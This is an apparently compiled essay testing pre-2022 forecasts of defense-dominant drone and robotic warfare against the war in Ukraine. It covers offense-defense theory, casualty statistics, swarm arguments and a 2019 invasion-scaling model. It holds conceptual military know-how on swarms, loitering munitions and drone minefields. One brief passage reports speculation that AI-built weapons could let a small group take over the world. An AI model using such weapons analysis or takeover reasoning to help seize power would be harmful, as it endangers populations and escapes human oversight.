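# Did pre-2022 forecasts of defense-dominant robotic warfare come true in Ukraine?

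## What it would mean for defense to be dominant

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested older forecasts of how new technology would change war. Some analysts had argued that cheap sensors, drones and artificial intelligence (AI) would make defending much easier than attacking. Others expected drone swarms to help the attacker, or thought weapons would matter less than how armies fought. Almost five years later, drones strike much of what moves near the front, and the front barely moves. This seems to support the analysts who predicted an advantage for defense, but whether it does depends on what "easier" means, which scholars of war have debated for decades.

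The forecasts concern the offense-defense balance, which is how costly it is to attack successfully compared with how costly it is to defend, for a given aim and form of conflict. Conditions are defense-dominant when an attacker must spend far more than the defender to succeed. Dominance is a matter of degree. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera observed in 1998 that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he called a period "offense dominant" if attack was easier than usual. Nearly every war shows some advantage for the defender, so finding one in Ukraine would do very little to confirm a forecast of defense dominance. The advantage would have to be unusually large, or to have grown as the new weapons arrived.

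### Putting a number on the balance

The modern debate goes back to Robert Jervis, who in 1978 separated the question of how far a dollar spent on attack goes against a dollar spent on defense from the question of how much a side gains by striking first. According to *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), most later writers kept only the question about spending.

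*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) defines the spending version of the offense-defense balance as the resources a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. In Lynn-Jones's 1995 example, the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend 3 million dollars to beat a defender who spends 1 million. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance in 1998 as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

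Garfinkel and Dafoe point out a difference between these similar-sounding definitions. On Lynn-Jones's wording, if an attacker needs 3 million dollars to overcome a defender's 1 million, it must need 6 million to overcome 2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on what the defender has deployed, so it can shift as both armies grow, even without new inventions. Garfinkel and Dafoe explore this possibility in their own model.

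Both definitions also treat victory as something an attacker either buys or fails to buy. To allow for luck and partial success, Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a function *F*(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. They then define two measures:

- *Ratio-for-success* fixes a level of success and looks for the cheapest attack that reaches it. It equals *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives that level.
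- *Success-from-a-ratio* fixes the ratio of spending and looks at how well the attacker does. If the defender invests *R* times as much as the attacker, it equals *F*(*D*/*R*, *D*).

Suppose a defender puts 1 million dollars into trenches, mines and drones. An attacker who spends 1 million has a 10 percent chance of taking the position, one who spends 3 million has an even chance, and one who spends 5 million has a 90 percent chance. The attacker then needs 3:1 for even odds and 5:1 for near certainty, and at equal spending succeeds one time in ten. Now let a new sensor raise the price of even odds to 6 million and cut the chance at equal spending to 2 percent. Both measures show a shift toward defense. (Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's spending on top of the fraction, so in their notation the shift runs from 1/3 to 1/6, and a higher number means an easier attack.)

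No war produces such a table. Lynn-Jones imagined making one through exercises at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander would get a fixed sum to buy weapons and troops at current prices. The attacking commander would get increasing sums, and the two forces would repeat the exercise until the attacker won, say, 70 or 90 percent of the time. Repeating this every year would isolate the effect of new technology. The war in Ukraine is a single run in which everything changes at once, so analysts have to rely on indirect evidence.

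### For what aim, at what level, against whom

A ratio like 3:1 is meaningful only if the attacker's objective is specified. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance, each one relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors.

The aim matters in Ukraine because the defending country also wants to retake land. Strong defense helps Ukraine hold a town, but when Ukraine attacks to retake one, Russia can use the same kinds of mines and drones against it. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a July 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the war heavily favors the defender and that this has held back Ukrainian counterattacks as well as Russian offensives. If defense became dominant only after Russia had seized a fifth of the country, that dominance now helps Russia keep the land.

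The balance between offense and defense can also differ by level of war. Military writers distinguish the tactical level (single fights), the operational level (whole campaigns) and the strategic level (the war and its political aims). For example, by an old tactical rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. An army that is smaller overall can still reach that ratio by massing in one place, provided the enemy does not notice beforehand.

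France in 1940 shows that a country can have strong defenses and still lose a war. The French had built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of their eastern border, and a frontal assault on it would have brought the attacker heavy losses. The line did not cover the Belgian frontier, probably in large part because of cost. Germany exploited that gap, and France fell in about six weeks.

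A defender can also lose slowly, without the attacker bypassing its defenses. In a hypothetical war, the attacker loses 30,000 soldiers a month and recruits 30,000, while the defender loses 10,000 and recruits 8,000. The defender is tactically dominant throughout, losing one soldier for every three the attacker loses, but its army shrinks by 2,000 a month while the attacking army stays the same size. After three years the defender is 72,000 soldiers short, and its line is thin enough that gaps appear.

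Lynn-Jones lists four rival definitions of the offense-defense balance, which disagree mostly about whether it depends on who is fighting. On the narrowest, technology alone determines the balance, so it is the same worldwide. Broader definitions add geography, domestic politics or nationalism, and the last makes military skill and the use of forces the main determinants, so the balance exists only between two particular states. A forecast that drones will favor the defender is a claim about technology, but the evidence from Ukraine concerns one pair of armies on one stretch of mostly open land, and it reflects the combined effects of technology and these other factors. *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, by Cogan and Panda, applies Glaser and Kaufmann's terms to Taiwan and concludes that drones can strengthen the island's defense by raising an invader's losses and complicating its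 supply, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt to Chinese countermeasures.

### The war in outline

The fighting began in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. That conflict settled into a stalemate of shelling and skirmishes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations tracker *War in Ukraine*. On February 24, 2022, Russia invaded the whole country. According to CSIS, Russian forces seized roughly 115,000 square kilometers in less than five weeks, and Ukraine had retaken about 75,000 by November.

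In 2023 the front hardened, and a Ukrainian counteroffensive that summer failed to break it. Russia then held the initiative for more than two years, taking Avdiivka in February 2024 and Pokrovsk in January 2026, both in Donetsk. In the spring of 2026 Russia began to lose more ground than it took. The front is now more than 700 miles long. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) reports that it has barely moved in four years.

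US-mediated talks have not brought a ceasefire. Russia still occupied about 20 percent of Ukraine in October 2026, and the war was continuing in December. Noonan (2026) wrote in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026* that the Kremlin had publicly accepted the risk that its long-range strikes pose to foreign diplomatic missions.

### Four signs to read the balance by

The simplest sign that defense is dominant is a slow advance. CSIS measures speed by dividing the straight-line distance the front shifted during an offensive by the number of days. It found an average of about 70 meters a day for the Russian drive from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, compared with 3,000 to more than 7,000 in the opening phase of 2022. The result depends on which offensives one picks, and an average over two years blends weeks of assault with weeks of waiting. A more serious problem is that a bad attack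 can also produce a slow advance. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe, who wrote the CSIS study, name poor tactics and training, corruption and low morale among the likely reasons for Russia's losses. They also name a strategy of attrition, and an army that mainly wants to wear its enemy down may not try to advance quickly.

Casualties per square kilometer taken come closer to the textbook idea of cost, but the figure becomes unreliable when little ground changes hands. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front, put it at 1,132 Russian casualties for July 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Russian forces make minimal gains despite record casualties, missile launches in July* (2026). The German report *Putins Krieg in der Ukraine* relays a figure of 3,424 for November, when Russia's net gain was under 20 square kilometers. The ratio had no meaning for September,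 because Russia ended that month with less territory than it started with, as Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia paid with more than 46,000 casualties*.

Russia's casualties per square kilometer in October depend on whether one counts gross or net territorial gains. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) cites ISW's estimate that Russia captured or consolidated 53 square miles (about 137 square kilometers) that month and Ukraine's figure of more than 54,000 Russian casualties. That is about 390 casualties per square kilometer. But Russia lost more than 53 square miles elsewhere on the front, so it had a net loss of territory despite those casualties.

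Sources disagree even on whether Russia gained or lost ground in November. ISW found a small Russian gain that month, while Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a newsletter that tracks the front, counted six straight weeks of net Russian losses up to November 30. Yevgeny Legalov, in *Выживает 1 из 15* ("One in 15 survives"), a Radio Svoboda report from July 2026, estimated about 290 killed and wounded per square kilometer taken, roughly a quarter of ISW's figure for November. Different months and different rules for what counts as taken ground probably explain much of the gap, but a casualty rate quoted without its method could be off by a factor of four.

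The exchange ratio, one side's losses divided by the other's in the same fighting, is the best guide to the tactical balance. CSIS estimates two to three Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one over most of the war, rising to nearly eight in the first half of 2026. But these totals for whole armies combine losses from Russian assaults, Ukrainian assaults, and shelling and bombing on days when nobody attacked. They also count soldiers but not money, so a defender who saves lives by spending heavily on drones and mines looks better on this measure than on Lynn-Jones's. And as the example of the two invented armies shows, a side can have a good exchange ratio and still be losing the war.

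A final sign of defense dominance is the absence of breakthroughs, in which an army opens a gap in the line and pushes enough force into it to keep going. This is the only sign that needs no casualty estimate. CSIS notes that Russia did not break through in nearly two years of fighting for Pokrovsk. But breakthroughs are rare in any war, and their absence can mean that commanders have stopped trying. Russian units have largely given up massed assaults for infiltration, in which a few soldiers at a time slip between enemy positions and take small pockets of ground without collapsing the line. A breakthrough is also a late indicator, because a front that is running out of infantry can look solid until the week it gives way.

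### Whose casualty figures

Two of these measures rest on casualty counts, which are unreliable. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* notes that wartime estimates are imprecise and that the sides have reasons to inflate or shrink them. Russia publishes almost no casualty figures. In January 2026, CSIS estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Kremlin's spokesman responded that only the Defense Ministry may publish losses, and that the estimate was in line with the roughly 1.23 million claimed by Ukraine's General Staff. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because CSIS drew partly on interviews with Ukrainian officials.

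The firmest figure for Russian deaths is a minimum. The Russian outlet Mediazona, working with the BBC and volunteers, had collected the names of over 160,000 Russian dead, according to PBS's *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine*. Estimates of the full number are much higher but roughly agree. CSIS estimated 275,000 to 325,000 by the end of 2025, and Meduza's *Russia’s military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) estimates about 300,000, using inheritance records as well as names. There is no list of the wounded, so every total that includes them relies heavily on guesswork.

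Ukrainian losses are even harder to estimate, and the exchange ratio depends on them. CSIS put Ukrainian deaths at 100,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2025. Meduza contrasts this estimate with UALosses, a volunteer database that listed about 87,000 Ukrainians killed and 85,900 missing. If all the missing were dead and 300,000 Russians had been killed, the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian deaths would be about 1.7 to 1. It would be lower if the Ukrainian list is incomplete, as the Russian one is. Meduza also found nearly equal numbers of dead officers, 6,534 Ukrainian and 6,168 Russian. This is hard to reconcile with a ratio above two to one, although Russia's larger share of enlisted men could explain part of the discrepancy.

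The definition of a casualty can by itself determine whether Russia appears able to replace its losses. CSIS compares 30,000 to 34,000 Russian casualties a month in 2026 with about 27,000 recruits and infers that Russia is probably losing men faster than it replaces them. But many of the wounded return to their units. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that irrecoverable losses, meaning the dead, the missing and those discharged on health grounds, were unlikely to have exceeded 600 a day over the previous year, or about 18,000 a month. The periods differ, and losses may have risen since. At that rate, however, 27,000 recruits a month would more than replace those losses, and the Russian army would be growing.

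## What was forecast before 2022

Four months before the invasion, T.X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argued that attackers were losing an advantage they had held since the last year of the First World War. His article, *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (Hammes 2021), appeared in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Hammes uses the spending definition of defense dominance but gives no figure for how much more an attacker must spend. His claim covers only the tactical level of war between major powers. He excludes fights against insurgents and other non-state groups because they follow a different pattern.

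### A history of shifts

Hammes thinks technology alone does not shift the balance between offense and defense. Castles made defense dominant for much of the Middle Ages because taking one was slow and expensive. Cannons ended that only after societies had built the economies and institutions to produce and supply them. He dates the next long period of defense dominance from the late US Civil War to near the end of the First World War. Factories produced huge numbers of rifled muskets and cannon, armies learned to build field fortifications, and governments could mobilize and pay for masses of men. An enemy could then quickly spot and shoot any unit moving above ground, so armies dug trenches and held them against larger forces. Generals kept ordering assaults even though the Crimean, Boer and Russo-Japanese wars had already shown what would happen.

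Germany restored movement by pairing new tactics with light machine guns and mortars, and later with tanks and aircraft. Hammes writes that offense has generally dominated at the tactical level in conventional wars since then.

That last step is the weakest part of the history. A century of offense dominance is hard to reconcile with Van Evera's observation that conquering is almost never easier than defending, or with some of the period's wars. The front in Korea barely moved during the last two years of fighting, and for much of the 1980s Iran and Iraq fought mostly along a nearly static front, with small gains and heavy losses. If attackers never had the standing advantage that Hammes attributes to them, new technology need not explain as much of a static front in Ukraine.

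### Why movement gives an attacker away

On land, the argument starts from the fact that an attacker has to move and a defender mostly does not. Defenders can watch with cameras and with receivers that pick up enemy radio and radar. These sensors emit no signal the enemy could trace. Satellites and drones cover what they miss. The defenders fight from prepared positions and reveal themselves only when they fire. Hammes expects even firing to become safe once remote-controlled weapons mature, because the crew can then sit some distance away.

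An attacker who wants to do more than launch missiles has to cross ground, and that movement creates what Hammes calls a signature, which sensors can detect. Weapons can then hit the moving unit from much farther away than in the past. Longer range also makes massing troops less valuable, because commanders can aim many distant weapons at one point instead.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a defender places one launcher per kilometer of front, each 10 kilometers behind the line. With a range of 15 kilometers, each launcher covers about 22 kilometers of the line, so about 22 launchers can reach any single point on it. With a range of 40 kilometers, about 77 launchers can reach that point. The longer range lets the defender concentrate about three and a half times as much fire on any one point without moving any launchers.

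Range alone favors neither side, because the attacker's launchers gain the same reach. Hammes's argument depends on range and movement together. Attackers may have to pass through a few chokepoints, while defenders can spread out as far as their weapons reach.

In this forecast, defenders use cheap drones as ammunition. Hammes thought it reasonable to expect a defender to launch "hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions" at each attack by a brigade, a unit of a few thousand soldiers. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. The estimate is the most specific number in the forecast for land warfare.

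One difficulty is that defenders must also move food, ammunition and relief troops along roads that the attacker's sensors can watch. The argument works best for a defender who has stockpiled supplies or can deliver them by some means whose loss would matter little.

Hammes allows that offense can stay dominant if the attacker adopts modern weapons and concepts while the defender relies on those of the 20th century, as happened when Azerbaijan fought Armenia in the autumn of 2020. Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions against forces whose air defenses were largely Soviet designs. In six weeks it retook much of the land it had lost in and around Nagorno-Karabakh in the 1990s, although the defenders had had more than two decades to fortify it.

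The exception is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to refute. After any successful attack, someone can say that the defender was out of date. A fair test requires judging how modern the defender was without relying on who won. The same war also fits the rival view that drones help the attacker.

### Beyond the land battle

Hammes applies the same reasoning to the sea. Launchers on land are easier to hide than warships because they can use buildings and hills as cover. Land-based forces also have more missiles, and each salvo costs less than one from a fleet. Their advantage is greatest in straits, where they can rely largely on cheap short-range missiles and smart mines. It shrinks with distance from the coast, and far enough out the offense regains it. Under water, Hammes expects attackers to keep their advantage in the deep ocean but lose it near chokepoints. A navy's best offensive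 option may be to send small autonomous drones to mine enemy ports.

The forecast of a defensive advantage in the air depends on lasers and high-powered microwaves, which were mostly still in testing. Hammes argues that missiles outrange most crewed aircraft, so an air war becomes a contest over whose bases survive. Drones and cruise missiles hidden in shipping containers could reach bases almost anywhere, which by itself favors the attacker. Lasers and microwaves would favor the defender because they need a lot of electricity. A defender can draw on the national grid and disguise a laser as an air conditioner on a roof, while an attacker has to bring a power supply. Hammes concedes that these weapons still faced numerous challenges.

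The conventional view was that attackers had the advantage in space, because an anti-satellite weapon costs less than a satellite. Hammes thought that large numbers of small, quickly replaceable satellites had probably reversed this, since an attacker must now hit many more targets to do serious damage. GPS was still vulnerable. Banks and communications networks depend on its timing signal, and the United States had no quick replacement, so an attack on it could give the attacker a temporary advantage.

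Hammes is more tentative about cyberattacks, although American officials had warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since 2012. Sustained intrusion is expensive to prepare, and disruption that lasts hours or weeks is hard to time with a ground attack. Stuxnet, the worm attributed to the United States and Israel, reportedly damaged about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, yet Iranian production rose during the same period. Hammes concludes that well-informed experts contradict each other, and that advocates of new weapons rarely know what effect those weapons will have until an open war.

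Defenders may also have an advantage in the electromagnetic spectrum, which is used for radio, radar and jamming. They can communicate over fiber-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam, and power their jammers from the electrical grid. A weapon that burns out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse could undo this advantage if defenders have not shielded their equipment.

Hammes thinks the most powerful attacks may cross from one domain to another, for instance by using missiles to cut an enemy's data cables. But they are far harder to organize than a defense, because an attacker has to synchronize a cyber operation that can take microseconds with a land campaign that takes weeks or years.

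### Would fewer countries attack?

Hammes concludes that aggression should become less likely as the attacker's chances of success fall, drawing on Van Evera's argument that war is more likely when conquest looks easy. This deterrent effect depends on leaders recognizing that defense has the advantage. Hammes notes that leaders who misread the balance between offense and defense have often started wars they expected to be short, such as the US Civil War and the First World War. Striking first does help the attacker, who chooses the time and place, but that advantage often runs out before the attacker reaches its goals.

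Hammes proposed using the shift to protect NATO's eastern members. In his view, the alliance lacked the money, will and infrastructure to keep enough tank units in the east, and could not move them there before Russia mobilized. He argued that NATO could afford to build thick defensive belts instead, using short-range drones, loitering munitions, cruise missiles, mines and improvised bombs, some as large as a shipping container holding 50,000 pounds of explosives.

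In the same passage, Hammes called a Russian invasion "both highly unlikely and not in keeping with Russian doctrine." Hammes was referring to an attack on the eastern states that NATO planned to reinforce, and Ukraine was not a member. The remark is therefore not a forecast about Ukraine, though it hardly suggests that Hammes expected a large Russian war.

### Eleven claims to test

Hammes gave no dates, and many of the systems in the argument were still maturing, so a claim that failed in 2022 could come true later. Put in a form that events can support or contradict, the claims are these:

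1. *Movement.* Any unit that moves near the front becomes visible and open to attack at much longer ranges than before. Armies that still drive columns up to the line without heavy losses would count against this.
2. *Volume.* Defenders launch hundreds or thousands of loitering munitions at each brigade-size attack.
3. *Mass.* Commanders concentrate long-range fire instead of troops, and massing troops brings less advantage than it used to.
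4. *Land balance.* Between modern armies, taking ground costs much more than holding it. Repeated breakthroughs at a moderate price would refute this.
5. *Outdated defenders.* A modern attacker can still beat a defender who has old weapons and methods.
6. *Sea.* Missiles, drones and mines launched from land dominate the waters near a coast, with less effect farther out.
7. *Air.* Missiles and drones threaten air bases, and lasers and microwaves then strengthen the defense.
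8. *Space.* Networks of many small satellites keep working under attack.
9. *Cyber.* Hacking helps with spying and disruption but gives attackers no reliable advantage on the battlefield. (Hammes leans this way without committing to it.)
10. *Spectrum.* Defenders cope with electronic warfare better than attackers do, thanks to cables and grid power.
11. *Deterrence.* Wars of conquest become less likely as defense comes to dominate.

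Claims 1 to 3 describe how armies would fight, and claim 4 describes who benefits. The first three could be right and the fourth wrong if, for example, attackers used the same cheap drones to kill defenders in their trenches and cut off their supplies, then walked into the empty positions.

### Swarms on the attacking side

The writers who expected drones to help attackers shared Hammes's main premise. In July 2014, Hammes wrote that the future belonged to weapons that were "small, many, and smart" rather than few and expensive. A 2015 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks cites this claim and quotes Robert Work, who later became US deputy secretary of defense. In January 2014, Work expected miniature robots to be numerous enough to saturate an adversary's defenses.

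Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then working at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote two reports on robot swarms. *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (Scharre 2014) defined swarms as groups of cooperating autonomous robots and said their advantages would be mass, coordination, intelligence and speed. *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (Scharre 2015) explained how they would beat a defense. Missile batteries run out of missiles, and a gun can point in only one direction at a time. A laser is cheap to fire, but it can engage only one target at once and generally needs several seconds to destroy it.

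Suppose a laser protects an air base out to 2 kilometers and needs 5 seconds per drone. Drones flying at 40 meters per second cross that distance in 50 seconds, so the laser stops ten. If thirty arrive together, twenty reach the base. Stopping them all would take three lasers, and every ten drones the attacker adds would require another laser. Whether this favors the attacker depends on prices and on what the drones hit. A laser that survives can fire again the next day, while the drones it shot down are gone. Scharre thought missile defense was already at a disadvantage because an attacking missile costs less than the interceptor that stops it, so an enemy need only buy more missiles.

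Scharre and Hammes appear to conflict largely because they use "defense" in different senses. Scharre's defenses are the interceptors around a ship or an air base, which a swarm must get past to destroy its target. In Hammes's land battle, the defender launches the swarm, and an advancing brigade cannot stop a thousand loitering munitions. Both expect cheap strikes to beat protection. Both could therefore be right about the same war, if drones regularly penetrated air defenses while neither army could advance. They do disagree over claim 7, because Hammes counted on lasers that Scharre expected swarms to overwhelm.

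Scharre also proposed a way for attackers to advance. The US Army had thousands of old vehicles that were too thinly armored to carry soldiers into future wars. Kits of sensors and controls could turn them into robots for tens of thousands of dollars each. These could lead an advance, flush out the enemy, make feints or go on suicide missions. This is the most direct answer to Hammes in the earlier literature. The robots would create a signature and the defender would hit many of them, but the attacker would lose robots instead of soldiers. Claim 1 could then be true and claim 4 false, provided that the robots cost less than the weapons that destroy them and that someone can hold the ground afterward.

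Other soldiers held similar views. In *Robotic Swarms in Offensive Maneuver* (2017), Jules Hurst, an army reserve captain, treated swarms as part of maneuver warfare, in which massed forces move fast to break through a front and exploit the gap. The paper appeared in the journal that published Hammes four years later.

In 2014 Scharre forecast that militaries that learn to use swarms well would have a significant advantage over those that do not. He did not claim that swarms would favor attackers in general. In March 2015 he added that enemy swarms might be "the real game-changer" (CNAS, 2015). Much of the technology comes from commercial firms and will be widely available, and other countries and armed groups have less invested in expensive ships and aircraft than the United States does. On this view, the important gap is between fast and slow adopters, which is close to Hammes's claim 5.

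By 2020, people concerned about advanced AI had taken the argument further. They calculated that 1,000 explosive drones would cost about as much as a tank, using what they considered a cautious estimate of 10,000 dollars each. An automatic gun turret might shoot down ten before the rest reached it, so a swarm that size could overrun anything in its path until its batteries ran out. Ordinary trucks could carry the drones, spare batteries and a small crew. These "drone carriers" would make tanks obsolete, and perhaps artillery too, much as aircraft carriers had made battleships obsolete.

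A critic can object that a fixed turret will cost less than a drone of equal power because it does not have to fly. The usual reply is that, even so, attackers can concentrate their drones in one place. Suppose a defender spreads 1,000 turrets evenly along 100 kilometers of front, and each can shoot down ten drones. Each kilometer then has ten turrets, which can stop 100 drones. If an attacker sends 1,000 drones to one kilometer, 900 get through.

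The reply works only against short-range defenses. If the defender's weapons are drones that fly 40 kilometers, they can also converge on the threatened kilometer (claim 3). Much then depends on whether the defender detects the attacker's buildup in time, so the disagreement is partly about whether an attacker can still hide one.

The same circle asked what would happen if AI quickly gave one side weapons that human engineers would need 20 years to develop. They expected an extremely large advantage, possibly enough for a small group to take over the world, as a few Spanish conquistadors overthrew empires. Because this forecast is about badly mismatched sides, it is compatible with defense dominance between equals, and a war in which both armies acquire drones at about the same pace offers little evidence for or against it.

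### O'Hanlon's forecast to 2040

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution was more cautious. In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018), he graded almost 40 kinds of technology by how fast they would improve. He expected the fastest change in computers, robotics and AI, and thought swarms of robots might "truly come of age" as both sensors and weapons. He expected most sensors and most large vehicles to improve only gradually. He wrote that the changes together "may or may not add up to a revolution," and gave no overall verdict on whether they would favor attack or defense. His policy brief of January 2022, a month before the invasion, drew largely on the same forecast (O'Hanlon 2022).

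In 2000, O'Hanlon examined 29 technologies and predicted revolutionary change in only two, computer hardware and software. In 2018, he thought he had been right about those two but should have added robotics, which he had placed one category below revolutionary. He concluded that scientific progress is easier to forecast than what armies will do with it. The political scientist Stephen Biddle goes further, arguing that how armies fight matters more than which weapons they have.

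O'Hanlon's forecast of gradual progress in sensors seems to contradict Hammes, who expected constant surveillance of the planet. O'Hanlon reasoned that visible light, infrared and most radar need a direct line of sight, and that water, soil and metal block them. But he also described a company, Planet, whose nearly 200 small satellites photographed the Earth's whole land surface every day, with software that could compare the images to detect military changes. More sensors and better processing can make surveillance far denser, even if each sensor hardly improves. A soldier under a roof or a few feet of earth still stays hidden, however many cameras pass overhead.

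O'Hanlon reported that quadcopters with a range of about a kilometer already cost only hundreds of dollars. He wrote that defenses against small swarms were underdeveloped and that some attacking drones would probably always get through. But he thought swarms could also be used for defense, for example against North Korean artillery aimed at Seoul. He gave more weight to jamming than swarm enthusiasts did, and thought it might cut a brigade off from its headquarters for long periods.

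O'Hanlon's related Brookings essay, *The role of AI in future warfare*, describes a scenario in which Russia seizes part of Estonia or Latvia sometime before 2040. NATO is defending a member, but it has to send an army on the offensive to retake the territory. Swarms of quadcopters, each carrying several kilograms of explosives, attack NATO's air bases, and small robots drop guided munitions on road convoys. The idea of attacking vehicles this way was already 20 years old. In 1998 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modeled an Iraqi armored attack on Saudi Arabia. It estimated that about 10,000 weapons, each releasing 40 submunitions, could destroy several thousand vehicles and stop the attack, at a cost of several billion dollars.

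The essay also estimates the number and cost of underwater drones needed to close the port of Riga. The approach is about 40 miles wide, so a single line with one drone per mile needs 40. Several lines, with an allowance for losses, would take 200 to 500 drones and cost at most several hundred million dollars, which Russia could easily afford.

Hammes had assumed that defense dominance would benefit the United States and its allies, because China and Russia would have to cross borders and seize territory. In O'Hanlon's scenario, Russia seizes territory before anyone can respond, and robots then help it mostly by defending that territory, so NATO faces all the disadvantages of the attacker. O'Hanlon still favored NATO to win a conventional war because of its much greater resources and strategic depth, but with considerable difficulty and a troubling risk of nuclear escalation.

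## A 2019 model of how more weapons shift the balance

Hammes and the swarm writers disagreed about whether cheap weapons would help attackers or defenders. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether the answer depends on how many weapons there are. They argue that when two neighboring countries both double their armies, the balance between attack and defense often shifts. In their models, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

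Their simplest example is a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall does little, because an invader can go around it. Finishing the wall doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection. They see the Maginot Line as a real example of an unfinished wall, and think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better in 1940 if both France and Germany had spent twice as much.

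### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their success function *F*(*A*, *D*) to a ground invasion, measuring success by the size of the force that gets through the defender's line. A larger force behind the line can usually take more territory, and it can attack the remaining defenders from the side and rear.

The idea that numbers matter in this way is older than the 2019 model. In 1960 the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that a front needs a minimum density of troops, below which an attacker can easily break through at weak points. John Mearsheimer and others later used the idea to estimate how many troops NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) presents a model with several dozen parameters, in which more troops help the attacker when armies are small and the defender when they are large. Garfinkel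 and Dafoe wanted a much simpler model that would isolate the cause of this result.

When both armies are small, the defender does not know where the attack will come and has to spread out, while the attacker can mass at a few places. As the armies grow, the attacker can mass at more places and get more troops through, an effect called gap exploitation. But only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place. Beyond some point they hit one another by mistake, block one another's way and make a better target for artillery. Once the defender approaches that limit along most of the front, the attacker cannot outnumber it by much anywhere. This effect, called defensive saturation, stops the attack because an attacker who only matches the defender's numbers will lose to troops fighting from cover.

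Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern in any form of conflict:

- *Local defense superiority.* An attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender covers as fully as possible.
- *Defensive saturation.* Above some level of investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
- *Gap exploitation.* At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have far better coverage than the defender at one or more points, and to succeed there.
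- *Aggregative success.* The whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at any one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other conflicts may show the same pattern without meeting all of them. The conditions also hold in a second model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which two sides search for undiscovered software flaws.

### The invasion formula

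In the invasion model, *A* attackers face *D* defenders along a front with *N* points where an attack could come. To break through at a point, the attackers need more than *B* times as many troops there as the defender has. Neither side can usefully put more than *M* at one point. The defender does best by spreading its troops evenly, and the attacker does best by filling one point after another to the limit. Point number *i* therefore receives this many attackers:

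*aᵢ* = max(0, min(*M*, *A* − *M* × (*i* − 1)))

The expected size of the force that breaks through is the sum, over all points from *i* = 1 to *N*, of

max(0, *aᵢ* − *B* × min(*M*, *D*/*N*))

Each defender cancels out *B* attackers at its own point, and any attackers left over go through.

For their graphs, Garfinkel and Dafoe chose 10 points, a required ratio of 2 (each unit of defenders cancels two units of attackers) and a maximum concentration of 1 (at most one unit of force fits at a point). If each side has 1 unit, the defender puts 0.1 at every point, and the attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, the attacker fills two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through in total. With 4 units each, it fills four points, but only 0.2 survives at each, so 0.8 gets through. With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point, enough to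 cancel a full unit of attackers, so nothing gets through.

The same formula also gives the force an attacker needs to get one whole unit through. The attacker needs 1.4 units against a defender with 1, 1.8 against 2, 5 against 4, and 10 against 4.5. With 10 units, the attacker has to fill every point on the front. No attack works against a defender with 5 units, because the front closes when *D* reaches *N* × *M* / *B*, regardless of the attacker's total force.

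Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Normandy landings of 1944. A long Allied deception campaign forced the Germans to spread out over many possible landing sites. Even so, the Allies suffered several times the German casualties, and Sword Beach was so crowded that the landing force seemed close to the largest useful size. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably. With far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything inland. Because these alternatives are hypothetical, the case shows how the mechanism works but does not test it.

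The pattern also depends on both sides growing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks, points out that an attacker who invests gains an advantage over a defender who does not. In the invasion formula, if the defender stays at 1 unit while the attacker grows from 1 to 4, the force that gets through rises from 0.8 to 3.2.

### Why a thin front can hold

Ukraine's front seems to contradict the model. If density closes a front, one this thinly held should be open, but it is nearly static. Long positional wars in the past usually involved consistently dense forces, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* (2025) cites an estimate by the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman of as few as six Ukrainian infantry per kilometer in some sectors, where several hundred troops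 would normally stand.

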